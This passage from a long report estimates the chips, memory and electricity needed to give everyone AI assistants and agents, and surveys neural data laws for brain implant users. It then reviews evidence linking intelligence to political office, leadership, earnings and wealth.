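Light chat for everyone would take about 4 percent of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, and just over one kilowatt-hour of electricity per person per year. If everyone chatted during the same eight hours, the chips needed would triple to about 12 percent of that stock. An all-day assistant for everyone would take about 13 times as many chips as the 2025 stock. Ten agents per person would take about 20 times as much electricity as the world uses.

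The last two rows are probably too pessimistic, because they assume that the model processes all its input from scratch for each request. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of what agents read is input they have already seen, and a data center can store the results of the first reading. Artificial Analysis's benchmark accounts for this by replaying real coding sessions and counting how many agents a system can run at an acceptable speed. A GB300 system ran about 61,000 agents per megawatt, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. At that rate, an all-day assistant for everyone would take about 90 gigawatts, roughly three times what all the chips sold through 2025 need. Ten agents per person would take 1.3 terawatts, or 40 percent of the world's electricity.

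These results also show that the H100-equivalent is a rough measure. A GB300 ran about 40 times as many agents at once as an older H200 (57.5 versus 1.4), although it does only about two and a half times as many 8-bit calculations per second.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from the supply of hardware instead. They project how many chips the memory industry can support from 2025 through 2027 and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient model, they get about 1.9 billion agents running at once, or one for every three of the roughly 5.5 billion people awake at any moment. With today's most capable models, agents on the same hardware would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour job, so that is about 33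 million to 167 million agents, or one for every 50 to 250 people in the world.

Companies also need chips for training, research and uses such as ranking social media posts. If a fifth of the new hardware served paying customers, as Li and Bye assume in their revenue estimate, there would be one top-tier agent for every 250 to 1,200 people.

A neural link would raise demand for compute a great deal only if it led people to keep an AI running all day, as Urban's third layer of mind would. Someone who communicates at 10 bits per second, the limit Zheng and Meister estimate, sends an AI the equivalent of two or three tokens per second. Most of the compute goes into what the AI reads and works out for itself.

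### Memory, packaging and electricity

AI chips need processors, fast memory and advanced packaging to join the two. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor production. Factories could therefore make more AI processors by making fewer for other products. The memory and packaging lines were already used almost entirely for AI chips, so growth in AI chip production depended on building more of these lines.

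Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but the shortage has since eased. TSMC's packaging shortfall was on course to shrink from about 20 percent of demand in early 2026 to about 10 percent by the end of the year, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce in TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*.

Memory use is harder to reduce because of how agents use it. While a model works, it stores what it has computed about everything it has read so far in a KV cache. For Kimi K2.6, an 8,000-token request needs about 280 megabytes, so a 128,000-token session needs about 4.5 gigabytes. Users share the model's parameters, but each has a separate cache, and the chips must reread all of it at every step of writing. An AI that remembered its user's entire day would need either a very large cache or some way to discard most of what it had read.

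On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, agents use about five times as many tokens as people use directly (7.3 trillion to 1.4 trillion). Downing reports that the agents' caches could worsen an existing memory shortage. Phones and laptops need memory too, so people may partly pay for AI in data centers through higher prices for their own devices.

The IEA expects the world's electricity consumption to grow by 2,100 terawatt-hours between 2025 and 2027, about twice what a hundredth of a chip for each person would need. But factories, air conditioners and electric cars will use most of the increase, and a data center needs its power in one place. Building the power lines and substations for a large site can take years, so a company may have the chips before it has the power to run them.

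Each AI task is using less energy, but people are giving AI more and bigger tasks. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave does in ten seconds. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that efficiency is improving at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy, yet the agency expects electricity use by AI-focused data centers to triple by 2030. That use rose 50 percent in 2025, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

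### Cheaper AI and dearer chips

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls by a factor of five to ten a year. Epoch AI puts the decline at a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) summarizes research that found no other transformative technology whose price had dropped so fast.

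Some of the decline comes from better use of the same machines. Nvidia reported in April 2026 that improved software had raised the output of GB300 systems by up to 2.7 times in six months. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents is growing nearly twice as fast as its raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold.

Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch calculates that this would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, or 5 million from Claude Opus 4.7, along with the accompanying input. At those rates, an all-day assistant that writes 35 tokens per second for 16 hours, or about 2 million tokens a day, would cost about $24 a day with Kimi or $120 with Claude. That is about $8,800 or $44,000 a year, more than most people in the world could pay. But if the price fell five- to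 tenfold a year, then in two years an assistant as good as the $8,800 one would cost between $88 and $350 a year.

The price of renting a GPU for an hour rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Epoch estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the number of Kimi K2.6 tokens the world could supply was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure is uncertain because it mixes small models with large ones and is partly a result of falling prices. Still, a single agent request uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat, according to Nvidia, which cites OpenRouter.

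Brockman doesn't think the world will have enough compute for everyone who wants it, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. He estimated that 10 or 20 million people use agents, compared with about a billion who use ChatGPT. Brockman has a reason to stress the shortage, because he has to persuade investors to pay for more data centers, but Epoch's figures also suggest that it will last.

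Epoch expects that in a compute shortage, the biggest models will go to whoever can make the most money with them, while everyday users move to smaller ones. These users might not notice any decline, because small models are improving so fast. Anthropic has already cut customers' quotas at peak hours to manage demand.

### The same model with a bigger budget

Two people who use the same AI model can get very different results if one of them can afford to run it more. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and the user can recognize a correct answer, then the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

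1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a student can afford one attempt at a problem and a company can afford 1,000. On an easy problem, where each attempt has a 90 percent chance of success, the student will probably succeed and the company almost certainly will. On a hard problem, where that chance is 0.1 percent, the student will almost certainly fail, but the company has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and extra attempts help less when good answers are hard to tell from bad ones. They help most with work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematical proofs.

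"Frontier-level" AI therefore depends partly on budget, and the budget keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. The price of matching last year's best result falls quickly, but achieving this year's best may cost as much as ever. By May 2026, Kimi K2.6 could do roughly what OpenAI's GPT-5 could do the previous August. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 was already well ahead of Kimi K2.6, though its output cost 7.5 times as much.

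Token use is already very unequal. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 700 million each. Epoch cites an estimate that all AI providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, which is about 1.6 million a month for each person on Earth. By that estimate, the average Meta employee used more than 400 times as many tokens as the average person.

Companies that own or develop AI have a further advantage because they can run it at cost, while their customers pay a markup. Epoch guesses that OpenAI charges twice what it costs to serve its GPT models. If so, a dollar buys OpenAI twice as much use of its own model as it buys a customer. OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is rising rapidly, according to Stewart. Greg Brockman predicts that AI will let small teams match the output of much larger ones, provided they can afford the compute (The Decoder,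 *Greg Brockman predicts AI will let small teams match the output*). But a large team can buy more of the same AI.

### Enough for everyone, or the same for everyone

The world already has enough chips to give everyone AI that is good enough for many everyday purposes, such as explaining a diagnosis or checking a lease, and falling prices keep increasing the number of these purposes. Other purposes will require better models. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

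An equal level is much harder to provide, because it depends on how much compute the biggest spenders use. If everyone had an equal share of the chips in Epoch's Kimi K2.6 estimate, each person would get about 63,000 tokens of output a day, assuming the amount of input typical of coding agents. By Epoch's estimate, Meta's employees use about a million each. Proposals for "universal basic compute", which would give everyone an allotment, could guarantee the adequate level without coming close to the equal one. Equality would also require a cap on what the biggest users consume, which could slow medical research as well as other work.

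Musk's planet of Kryptonians would require close to the equal level. For other kinds of power, the adequate level may be enough. If a landlord sends a tenant an eviction notice with the wrong date, a cheap model can find the mistake, and the landlord gains nothing by running a better model a thousand times. If the case depends on evidence in 40,000 pages of company email, the landlord's budget for compute could decide the outcome.

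## Whether neural data laws give implant users control

A person with a neural link can't afford a data center, but she supplies the brain recordings that the companies around her need. Six US states have passed laws on such recordings since 2024. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counted five before Delaware's governor signed the sixth in September 2026. Chile has protected brain data in its constitution since 2021, and European law covers it along with other personal data.

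The stronger laws let a customer copy her recordings, have them deleted and stop the company from selling them. None clearly entitles her to the decoder that the company trained on them, and none requires the company to keep her implant working. Several of the American laws also exempt medical research, which may leave out most current users, since nearly everyone with a neural link is in a trial.

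### The senator's headset

Guido Girardi, a former Chilean senator, bought an Insight headset from the American company Emotiv, which picks up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. He used the free license and found that he couldn't export his recordings without paying for the "PRO" version, according to a case summary from Mexico's Supreme Court, SCJN's *Rol N° 105.065-2023 Girardi/Emotiv Inc* (2025). Emotiv kept the recordings in its cloud.

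Girardi sued Emotiv, alleging that it had not obtained informed consent and did not let users delete their data, according to OlarteMoure's *Historic data protection ruling*. He relied on a 2021 constitutional amendment, which he had proposed, that requires special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. He lost in the court of appeals, but in August 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered Emotiv to erase his data, the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported.

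Girardi got his recordings deleted, but he did not get the free copy that Emotiv's license had denied him. Deletion protected his privacy without harming him, because he didn't need the headset. Someone who speaks through an implant would have a harder time deciding whether to delete her recordings, since the company may need them to keep her decoder accurate.

The ruling also left the amendment's scope unclear. According to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, the amendment clearly covers more than the raw electrical signal, but doesn't settle how far it protects a score or profile that software produces from the signal.

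### What counts as neural data

American states have drawn the line in different places.

| Law | Signals that count | Conclusions that software draws |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado (2024) | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | The company needs consent if they reveal something sensitive, such as a health condition |
| California (2024) | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Personal information if the company uses them to build a profile |
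| Montana (2025) | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Data "associated with neural activity" counts, but pupil size and breathing rate don't |
| Connecticut (2025) | Brain and spinal cord only | The user may see them unless this would reveal a trade secret |

Suppose a headset detects from brain waves that a driver is drowsy, and a dashboard camera detects the same thing from her eyelids. California Legislature's *SB-1223 Consumer privacy* (2024) treats the headset's recording as neural data but excludes anything inferred from "nonneural information", so the camera's inference falls outside the definition. Delaware's broader law, which takes effect in January 2027, treats an inference from any data as sensitive when a company uses it to reveal a sensitive category, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*.

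The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) protects neural data as a type of "biological data", which it defines as data that someone uses, or intends to use, for identification. A company could argue that the law doesn't cover recordings it uses only to move a cursor. The legislators probably meant to cover them, because they also declared that neural data always contains information that may link it to a particular person.

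California's definition of neural data could be broad. If an implant decodes a woman's attempted speech into an email, the email is information generated by measuring her nervous system. Read literally, the law might treat everything she writes this way as neural data. But once the text reaches an AI company, it looks the same as typed text.

The broadest definitions are in documents that give users no enforceable rights. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on neurotechnology, which Smedley (2025) describes as the first global framework of its kind. According to UNESCO, it covers neural data and other data that can reveal mental states. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* reports that the recommendation calls for governments to forbid any pressure on people to use neural enhancement.

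The *MIND Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover eye movements, heart rhythms and voice as well as brain signals. It would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a year and up to $10 million to study the subject. Its sponsors worry about companies that combine neurotechnology, AI and data infrastructure, and want the FTC to consider common technical standards and device maintenance for people whose trials have ended. Those measures would help implant users more than another consent form, but the bill calls only for recommendations.

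### Consent, copies, deletion and sale

Colorado and Connecticut require a company to get consent before it processes neural data. California lets a company process the data without consent, but gives users a right to limit how the company uses it. *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) explains that this right applies only when the company uses the data to infer characteristics about someone. Working out where a user wants to move a cursor may not count as inferring a characteristic.

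Consent gives a user less control when her device can't work without her data. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) requires a company to stop processing a user's data within 15 days after she withdraws consent, and bars it from refusing service or raising the price because she used her rights. But the company doesn't have to provide a service that depends on data it no longer collects, so a user whose implant needs that data in effect switches it off if she withdraws consent altogether.

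An implant user can do better by refusing only some uses of her data. Connecticut requires fresh consent before a company uses personal data for an important new purpose that doesn't fit the original one. She could let the company decode her speech but object if it began using the recordings to develop advertising. She would have a harder time objecting if it used them to improve the decoder, because the company could call that part of the service she signed up for.

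Connecticut also lets users get a copy of their data in a portable format, normally within 45 days and free once a year. The copy can include only what the company has kept. Neuralink said in 2024 that its implant produced about 200 megabits of electrode data per second (1,024 electrodes, 20,000 samples a second, 10 bits each) but could transmit only about one megabit per second, so most of the raw data, which would fill about 2.2 terabytes a day, never leaves the implant.

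Deletion matters partly because old recordings may become more revealing as AI improves. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law, asked what companies will be able to read five years from now in data collected today (Truthout's *States Pass Neural Privacy Laws to Protect Brain Data Collected by Devices*). Colorado's rules require a company to delete sensitive data, or make it permanently anonymous or inaccessible, after a user withdraws consent.

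Delaware will have the strictest limits on sales. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*, from January a company there may sell sensitive data only if the consumer consents and the sale is strictly necessary for a product she asked for. Montana requires separate consent that names the recipient, and protects users against disclosure to their employers and insurers.

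California and Connecticut don't count a transfer of neural data as a sale if it is part of a merger or bankruptcy. This is a large exception for implant users, because implant makers have usually abandoned patients when they ran out of money. A struggling company's neural recordings may be among the few things left to sell. In California, the buyer must at least warn users before using the data in ways that break the original promises.

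Companies offered little of this voluntarily. *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024), a report for the Neurorights Foundation, examined the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies and found that 29 appeared to have access to users' neural data with no meaningful limits. Just over half explicitly let users withdraw consent, and only 14 let them delete their data. The foundation campaigns for neural data laws, and the report covers what company policies allowed, which may be more than the companies actually did. The report also excludes medical implants like Neuralink's.

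### Who the laws leave out

Many privacy laws apply only to companies that handle data from a large number of people. Colorado's usual threshold is 100,000 people a year, about 500 times the number in the world who have a permanent implant for controlling movement or devices. Delaware's will be 10,000 residents, or 5,000 for a company that earns more than a fifth of its revenue by selling data. California covers companies that handle fewer people's data if they have more than about $25 million in annual revenue, which an implant startup without a product on the market may not have. Connecticut's law is much better for implant users because it covers companies that handle sensitive data, however few customers they have.

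But Connecticut exempts data from research on human subjects and health information already protected by HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law. HIPAA gives patients a right to see their medical records, though a hospital can suspend that right during a trial if the participant agreed to this when she enrolled. HIPAA also doesn't apply to every company that makes a device.

The Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025) normally lets users see and delete their neural data, but people who join a clinical trial lose both rights, and the consent form must tell them so. There is a decent reason to prevent deletion, since a trial's results could become unreliable if participants removed their data after seeing how it was going. But that doesn't explain why participants shouldn't have a copy.

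Montana's law may not cover an ordinary implant company. Legislators added neural data to an existing genetic privacy law but did not change its definition of a covered "entity". Montana Legislature's *30-23-102. Definitions, MCA* (2025) defines an entity as an organization that sells genetic tests or collects, uses or analyzes genetic data. A company that handles neural data but not genetic data seems to fall outside this definition.

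Vermont has the opposite problem. Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026) recognizes broad rights to mental privacy, freedom of thought and protection from unauthorized changes to "mental functions critical to personality", but it doesn't define these terms or provide a penalty. An advisory council must propose definitions by January 2027. In February, Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) listed the Vermont bill among those that would let individuals sue, but the version the governor signed in May doesn't.

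### What European law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person and gives extra protection to health data, though it doesn't mention neural data. Users can demand a copy of their data, ask for its deletion, and have data they provided sent to another company. European regulators interpret "provided" to include what a device observes about its user, but not what the company infers from it. Member states can limit some of these rights for research.

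The EU's Data Act does more for users who want to switch. It gives people who own or rent a connected device a right to the data it generates, continuously and in real time where technically feasible. They can also have the manufacturer send the data to another company. A live feed is much more useful to an implant user than a yearly download, because a second company could use it to run a competing decoder on the implant she already has, letting her change software without surgery.

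The Act's exceptions again affect neural links heavily. The smallest manufacturers, generally those with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in revenue, don't have to comply. The right to send data to another company doesn't cover products still in testing unless the contract allows it. The Act also excludes conclusions drawn from the data by complex proprietary algorithms, which probably include a decoder's output. Users also can't send their data to Google, Apple or any other company that the EU has designated a "gatekeeper". This keeps the data away from the largest platforms but also excludes some of the companies best able to build an alternative.

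### One user, three demands

Suppose a woman buys an implant that turns her attempted speech into text. After four years, the manufacturer plans to stop supporting it. She demands her recordings, the decoder trained on them, and continued service. The table covers the case where she is a paying customer, not a trial participant, and the company is large enough for the law to apply.

| Where she lives | Her recordings | The decoder | Continued service |
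|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Connecticut or Delaware (from 2027) | Yes | Doubtful, because the company can protect trade secrets | No, though the company can't cut her off in retaliation |
| California | Yes | Arguable | No, though the company can't cut her off in retaliation |
| Montana | Only if the company also handles genetic data | Probably not | No |
| Vermont | No procedure for getting them | No | No |
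| Chile | Unclear, since Girardi won deletion and not a copy | Unclear | No |
| European Union | Yes, possibly as a live feed | Probably not | No |

Her demand for the decoder is the hardest to judge. The decoder consists of general code that the company wrote and parameters that it fitted to her neurons. She can reasonably claim that those parameters are information about her. A 2024 California law strengthened that claim by providing that personal information can exist in AI systems "that are capable of outputting personal information" (IAPP's *New laws in California look to the future of privacy and AI*). A decoder that turns her brain signals into her words might qualify as such a system. But if she won, she might receive a file of numbers that is useless without the company's code.

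Her recordings would be more useful to a competitor that could also get the live signal from her implant, because it could use them to train a decoder for that implant. If she got a new implant, its electrodes would pick up different neurons, so the old recordings would help much less.

This limits how much bargaining power data rights can give a user. In the earlier example, she and her supplier produce 100 together, switching to a rival costs her 60, and she gets 70. If a copy of her recordings cut the switching cost by 10, she would get 75. If a live feed let her avoid surgery and cut the cost to 10, she would get 95. A rule that opened the implant to other companies' software would help her far more than a right to download her past recordings.

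These laws govern what a company does with information, so none of them supports her third demand, that the company keep employing engineers. For that she needs the protections against abandonment that ethicists have proposed, such as bonds and insurance.

### Would ownership be better?

When Connecticut's law passed, the state's attorney general, William Tong, said that people have "a personal property and interest in this information" (Hughes, 2025, *Connecticut expands privacy law as attorney general stresses consumer protection*). The law gives them privacy rights, which work differently from property rights.

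A person keeps her privacy right after she hands over the information, so she can let a company use her recordings in March and withdraw permission in June. Property can be sold for good, after which the seller can't require the buyer to destroy it.

Supporters of data ownership like that owners can charge for their data. Companies that now collect recordings for free would have to offer payment, and might collect less. Ownership would also help users control uses that nobody has thought of yet. In Grossman and Hart's theory, the owner decides whatever the contract doesn't cover, whereas data laws mostly give users specific rights and leave the company to decide the rest. Rules like Connecticut's on using data for new purposes narrow this difference but don't remove it.

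The objection is that most people would sign away ownership of their recordings when they got the implant. A company could require users to sell it them all, and someone who needs the implant to speak would probably agree. Pamela Samuelson argued in *Privacy as Intellectual Property?* (2000) that ordinary property rules let buyers resell what they bought, while people who disclose personal information usually want to limit who else gets it. Recordings are also easy to copy, and once a company has them, the user can't physically prevent misuse and can only hope to find out about it and sue.

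Courts have been wary of giving people property rights in material taken from their bodies. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a leukemia patient discovered that his doctor had used cells from his spleen to develop a patented cell line. California's Supreme Court held that he didn't own the cells after surgeons removed them, partly because it feared that such claims would obstruct research. It did let him sue the doctor for not disclosing the plan to use them. A patient whose brain recordings helped train a valuable decoder might likewise get compensation if the company misled her, but no share in the decoder.

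On balance, privacy rights that can't be signed away are better for implant users than ownership of their neural data. Users would earn little from these rights, but a user desperate to keep her implant can't lose them in one bad deal.

### Models that already exist

Deleting a user's recordings doesn't remove what a model has learned from them. To be sure of removing it, the company usually has to retrain the model without them, and neither California's nor Connecticut's law clearly requires retraining when one user asks for deletion.

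Regulators can make a company delete models built with improperly obtained data. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. European data protection authorities said in 2024 that they could order a company to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed data. But officials decide when to use these powers, and they don't help a user who gave valid consent and later regretted it.

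A property right can bring its owners money without giving them control. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors held copyrights and sued together, but Anthropic kept its models. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was lawful, so the authors' leverage came from how Anthropic had acquired the books.

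### Data as labor

A bolder proposal would pay people for data as they produce it. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) argues that producing data is work that makes AI possible, although technology companies treat data as a free by-product of using their services. The paper acknowledges that a few large companies have great power over what they pay, and suggests that competition, government and unions of data workers could counter it.

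Users may earn disappointingly little from their data. If Meta had given away its entire 2024 profit of $62 billion, each of its roughly 3.35 billion daily users would have received about $19. That figure overstates the value of their data, since the profit also depended on Meta's software, data centers and advertisers.

An individual also has little to withhold. A model's error usually falls slowly as the amount of training data grows, roughly as

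error = A × n^(−b)

where n is the number of people who contribute equal amounts, and A and b are constants. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found a value of b close to 0.1 for language models. The value for brain recordings could be quite different, but 0.1 will do as an illustration. If one of a million people withdraws before the company trains its next model, the error rises by 0.00001 percent, which nobody would notice. If half of them withdraw together, it rises by about 7 percent. That might be enough to make the company negotiate, but half a million people would have to agree and stick to it.

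Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, who also co-wrote the data-as-labor paper, reply in *Radical Markets* (2018) that data can keep its value because AI moves on to harder tasks that need more data. This is plausible for unusual data. A surgeon's recordings during a rare operation might be worth a lot, while another hour of someone scrolling through a feed would be worth almost nothing.

Today's implant users have some of the world's most unusual data. If a company has 20 of them and one leaves, the same formula gives a rise in error of about 0.5 percent, though the rise could be much greater if her condition or electrode placement is unique. That gives her some leverage, but she is probably in a trial, where several of the data laws don't apply. She can stop coming to the sessions, which would deprive the company of future recordings, but she could also lose the support of the engineers who keep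 her implant working.

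## Whether greater mental ability brings wealth and political power

More intelligent people are more likely to win political office and earn high salaries. Intelligence is less strongly linked to wealth, and countries that educate their whole population don't reliably become more democratic as a result. This evidence comes from ordinary differences in ability and schooling, because no implant has yet made a healthy person more intelligent.

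### Winning office

For decades the Swedish military gave about 90 percent of young men a reasoning test much like an IQ test. Men who scored at least 5 out of 9 also had an interview with a psychologist, who graded their leadership potential. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) matched these scores to records of everyone who ran for a municipal council or the national parliament. For men born from 1951 to 1980, average scores rise with each step up in office.

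| Group | Reasoning score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Council candidates who lost | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Elected councilors | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Mayors | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Members of parliament | 6.7 | 6.8 |

Swedish members of parliament (MPs) scored 0.84 standard deviations above the average man on reasoning. The standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and someone one standard deviation above average outscores about 84 percent of people. If MPs' scores are as spread out as everyone else's, each extra standard deviation multiplies a man's chance of being an MP by e^0.84, or about 2.3. Parliament has 349 seats and Sweden had about 7.1 million eligible voters in 2010, so a man who moved from the average to one standard deviation above it would raise his chance from roughly 1 in 29,000 to 1 in 12,500.

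Dal Bó and colleagues found that the gap in reasoning scores between elected councilors and their own siblings was 70 percent as large as the gap between councilors and the whole population, so a privileged upbringing seems to explain only part of the councilors' high scores. Councilors' fathers had earned about as much as other men of their generation, while the fathers of doctors and of chief executives at large companies had earned far more. Family money seems to have mattered less in local politics than at the top of big companies.

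Swedish municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP and employ a fifth of its workers, so the people who run them have real power. This is good evidence that ability can lead to political power without first leading to wealth.

This is unusually easy in Sweden, though. Parties pay for campaigns, mostly with tax money, and the vast majority of candidates who campaign for personal votes spend less than $600. Ability may count for less where candidates have to raise millions. Even in Sweden, anyone who wants office has to join or found a party, and the party decides who goes near the top of its list.

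Many of the ablest people also choose careers outside politics. In 2011, Swedish doctors averaged 7.4 on the reasoning test and MPs averaged 6.4, though the two groups had almost the same leadership scores. Mayors had exactly the same averages as chief executives of companies with 25 to 249 employees, who earned about 50 percent more.

### Leading other people

Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and Leadership*, pooled 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both traits follow a bell curve, the chance that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people is also the better leader is

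½ + arcsin(0.21)/π ≈ 57 percent

The true link may be stronger, because many studies include only people whom employers hired partly for their intelligence. Similarly, height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players score most, but it matters enormously for becoming a professional. Correcting for this "range restriction" raised the correlation to 0.27 and the chance to about 59 percent.

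Judge himself thinks personality matters more. University of Florida's *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004) quotes him attributing Bill Clinton's and Ronald Reagan's charisma partly to extroversion. But DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) point out that earlier reviews hadn't tested intelligence and personality together, so nobody could tell how much each contributed to leaders' effectiveness on its own. Personality traits correlated with effectiveness at 0.16 to 0.24, much like intelligence.

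Very high intelligence may even make someone seem a worse leader. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed in 1985 that people more than about one standard deviation below a leader have trouble following her reasoning, while people above her can find fault with it. Her influence is then the share of the group that can follow her minus the share that can criticize her:

influence = [Φ(x) − Φ(x − 1)] − [1 − Φ(x)]

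Here x is the number of standard deviations she is above the group's average, and Φ(x) is the share of the group below her. Her influence is greatest at x = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2, which is 18 IQ points above average.

*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested whether leaders are rated lower once their IQ passes a certain point. About 2,900 colleagues rated 379 mid-level managers, mostly in Europe, though only 171 of the managers had taken an intelligence test. The managers' ratings peaked at an IQ of about 120, close to the 124 that the theory predicted, and were already falling at 128.

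Suppose an implant raised one person's intelligence to three standard deviations above the rest of her group. By Simonton's formula, she would have about a tenth of the influence she would have at the intelligence level that maximizes it. But the formula assumes that she doesn't simplify what she tells people, and an AI that explains things well could help her simplify it. If everyone in the group gained three standard deviations, each person's influence would stay the same.

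The ratings also measure how good the managers seemed, not what they achieved. Antonakis and colleagues think intelligence matters greatly for results. They cite a correlation of 0.55 between the estimated intelligence of US presidents and historians' ratings of their performance. They also cite research finding that the brightest presidents entered office with the narrowest margins of victory.

### Earnings and wealth

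Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied the military test scores of about 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then leveled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. Fortune (2023) reports that the study attributes extreme success more to "family resources or luck" than to ability. That is an inference, because a plateau in test scores doesn't show what else set the highest earners apart.

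The plateau may also be specific to Sweden. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis with about 336,000 Finnish men and found that ability rose fastest near the top of the pay scale. He and two colleagues then found the same pattern in Norway. In both countries, the top 1 percent of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024).

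Terviö couldn't explain why Sweden was different. He got nearly the same curve in Finland with coarse grades as with precise scores, so the difference probably isn't due to Sweden's coarse grading, in which the top grade covers everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above average. One possible explanation is that some business owners take their income as capital gains instead of wages, so they don't appear among the top earners. If so, these studies miss many of the people who own the most.

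The Swedish study also measures how intelligent high earners are, whereas the merger argument depends on how much more people earn when they become more intelligent. In Finland, average earnings rise with test scores at every level, but a quarter of the men at the 10th percentile of earnings scored at least as high as the typical man at the 80th. Ability is more closely linked to invention. About 7 percent of Finnish men with the highest score on a test of visual reasoning have filed patents, compared with less than 1 percent of those below the median.

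Personality also matters for pay. The economist Lindqvist used Swedish military records to examine what keeps men out of the lowest-earning tenth. One extra standard deviation of non-cognitive ability, such as persistence and emotional stability, lowered the risk of being in that group by 4.7 percentage points. The same gain in cognitive ability lowered it by only 0.2 points once he controlled for non-cognitive ability. A neural link that improved someone's reasoning might do little for her persistence, although an AI that reminded her of deadlines could help.

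The market value of reasoning can also change. *Evolving Returns to Personality* (2024) reports that in Finland the payoff to cognitive skills fell between 2001 and 2015, while the payoff to non-cognitive skills rose. Hasl compared Americans born about two decades apart and found that IQ had about the same influence on education and jobs in both groups. Both comparisons mostly predate useful AI assistants, which could make ordinary reasoning much cheaper.

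Salaries are a poor guide to who owns assets. In *Do You Have to Be Smart to Be Rich?*, Zagorsky (2007) studied 7,403 Americans, mostly in their early and mid-forties. After adjusting for other factors, he found that each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, but he found no clear link between IQ and wealth. Without the adjustments, IQ had a correlation of about 0.30 with income and 0.16 with wealth.

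By those estimates, 15 more IQ points would bring someone roughly $3,500 to $9,200 more a year, which is enough to make a real difference to a household but not to give it any control over a data center.

Zagorsky's result probably understates the effect of ability on wealth. Adjusting for something that intelligence affects, such as schooling, hides part of intelligence's effect. People in their forties also have decades left to save, and ordinary surveys rarely include billionaires. Ability does lead some people to buy capital. *IQ and Stock Market Participation* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2011) found that, among Finnish men with similar incomes and wealth, those with higher IQ scores were more likely to own shares.

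Families also pass on wealth in ways other than through inborn ability. Black, Devereux and colleagues (2020), in *Poor Little Rich Kids?*, found that Swedish adoptees' wealth resembled their adoptive parents' more than their biological parents', even before the adoptees inherited anything. If inborn ability were the main cause, the biological parents should have mattered more.

### Educating a whole population

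Educated countries tend to be democratic. In *From Education to Democracy?*, Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson and Yared (2005) found that countries whose schooling rose faster between the 1960s and the 1990s did not become more democratic than others. They concluded that older differences between countries had produced both education and democracy.

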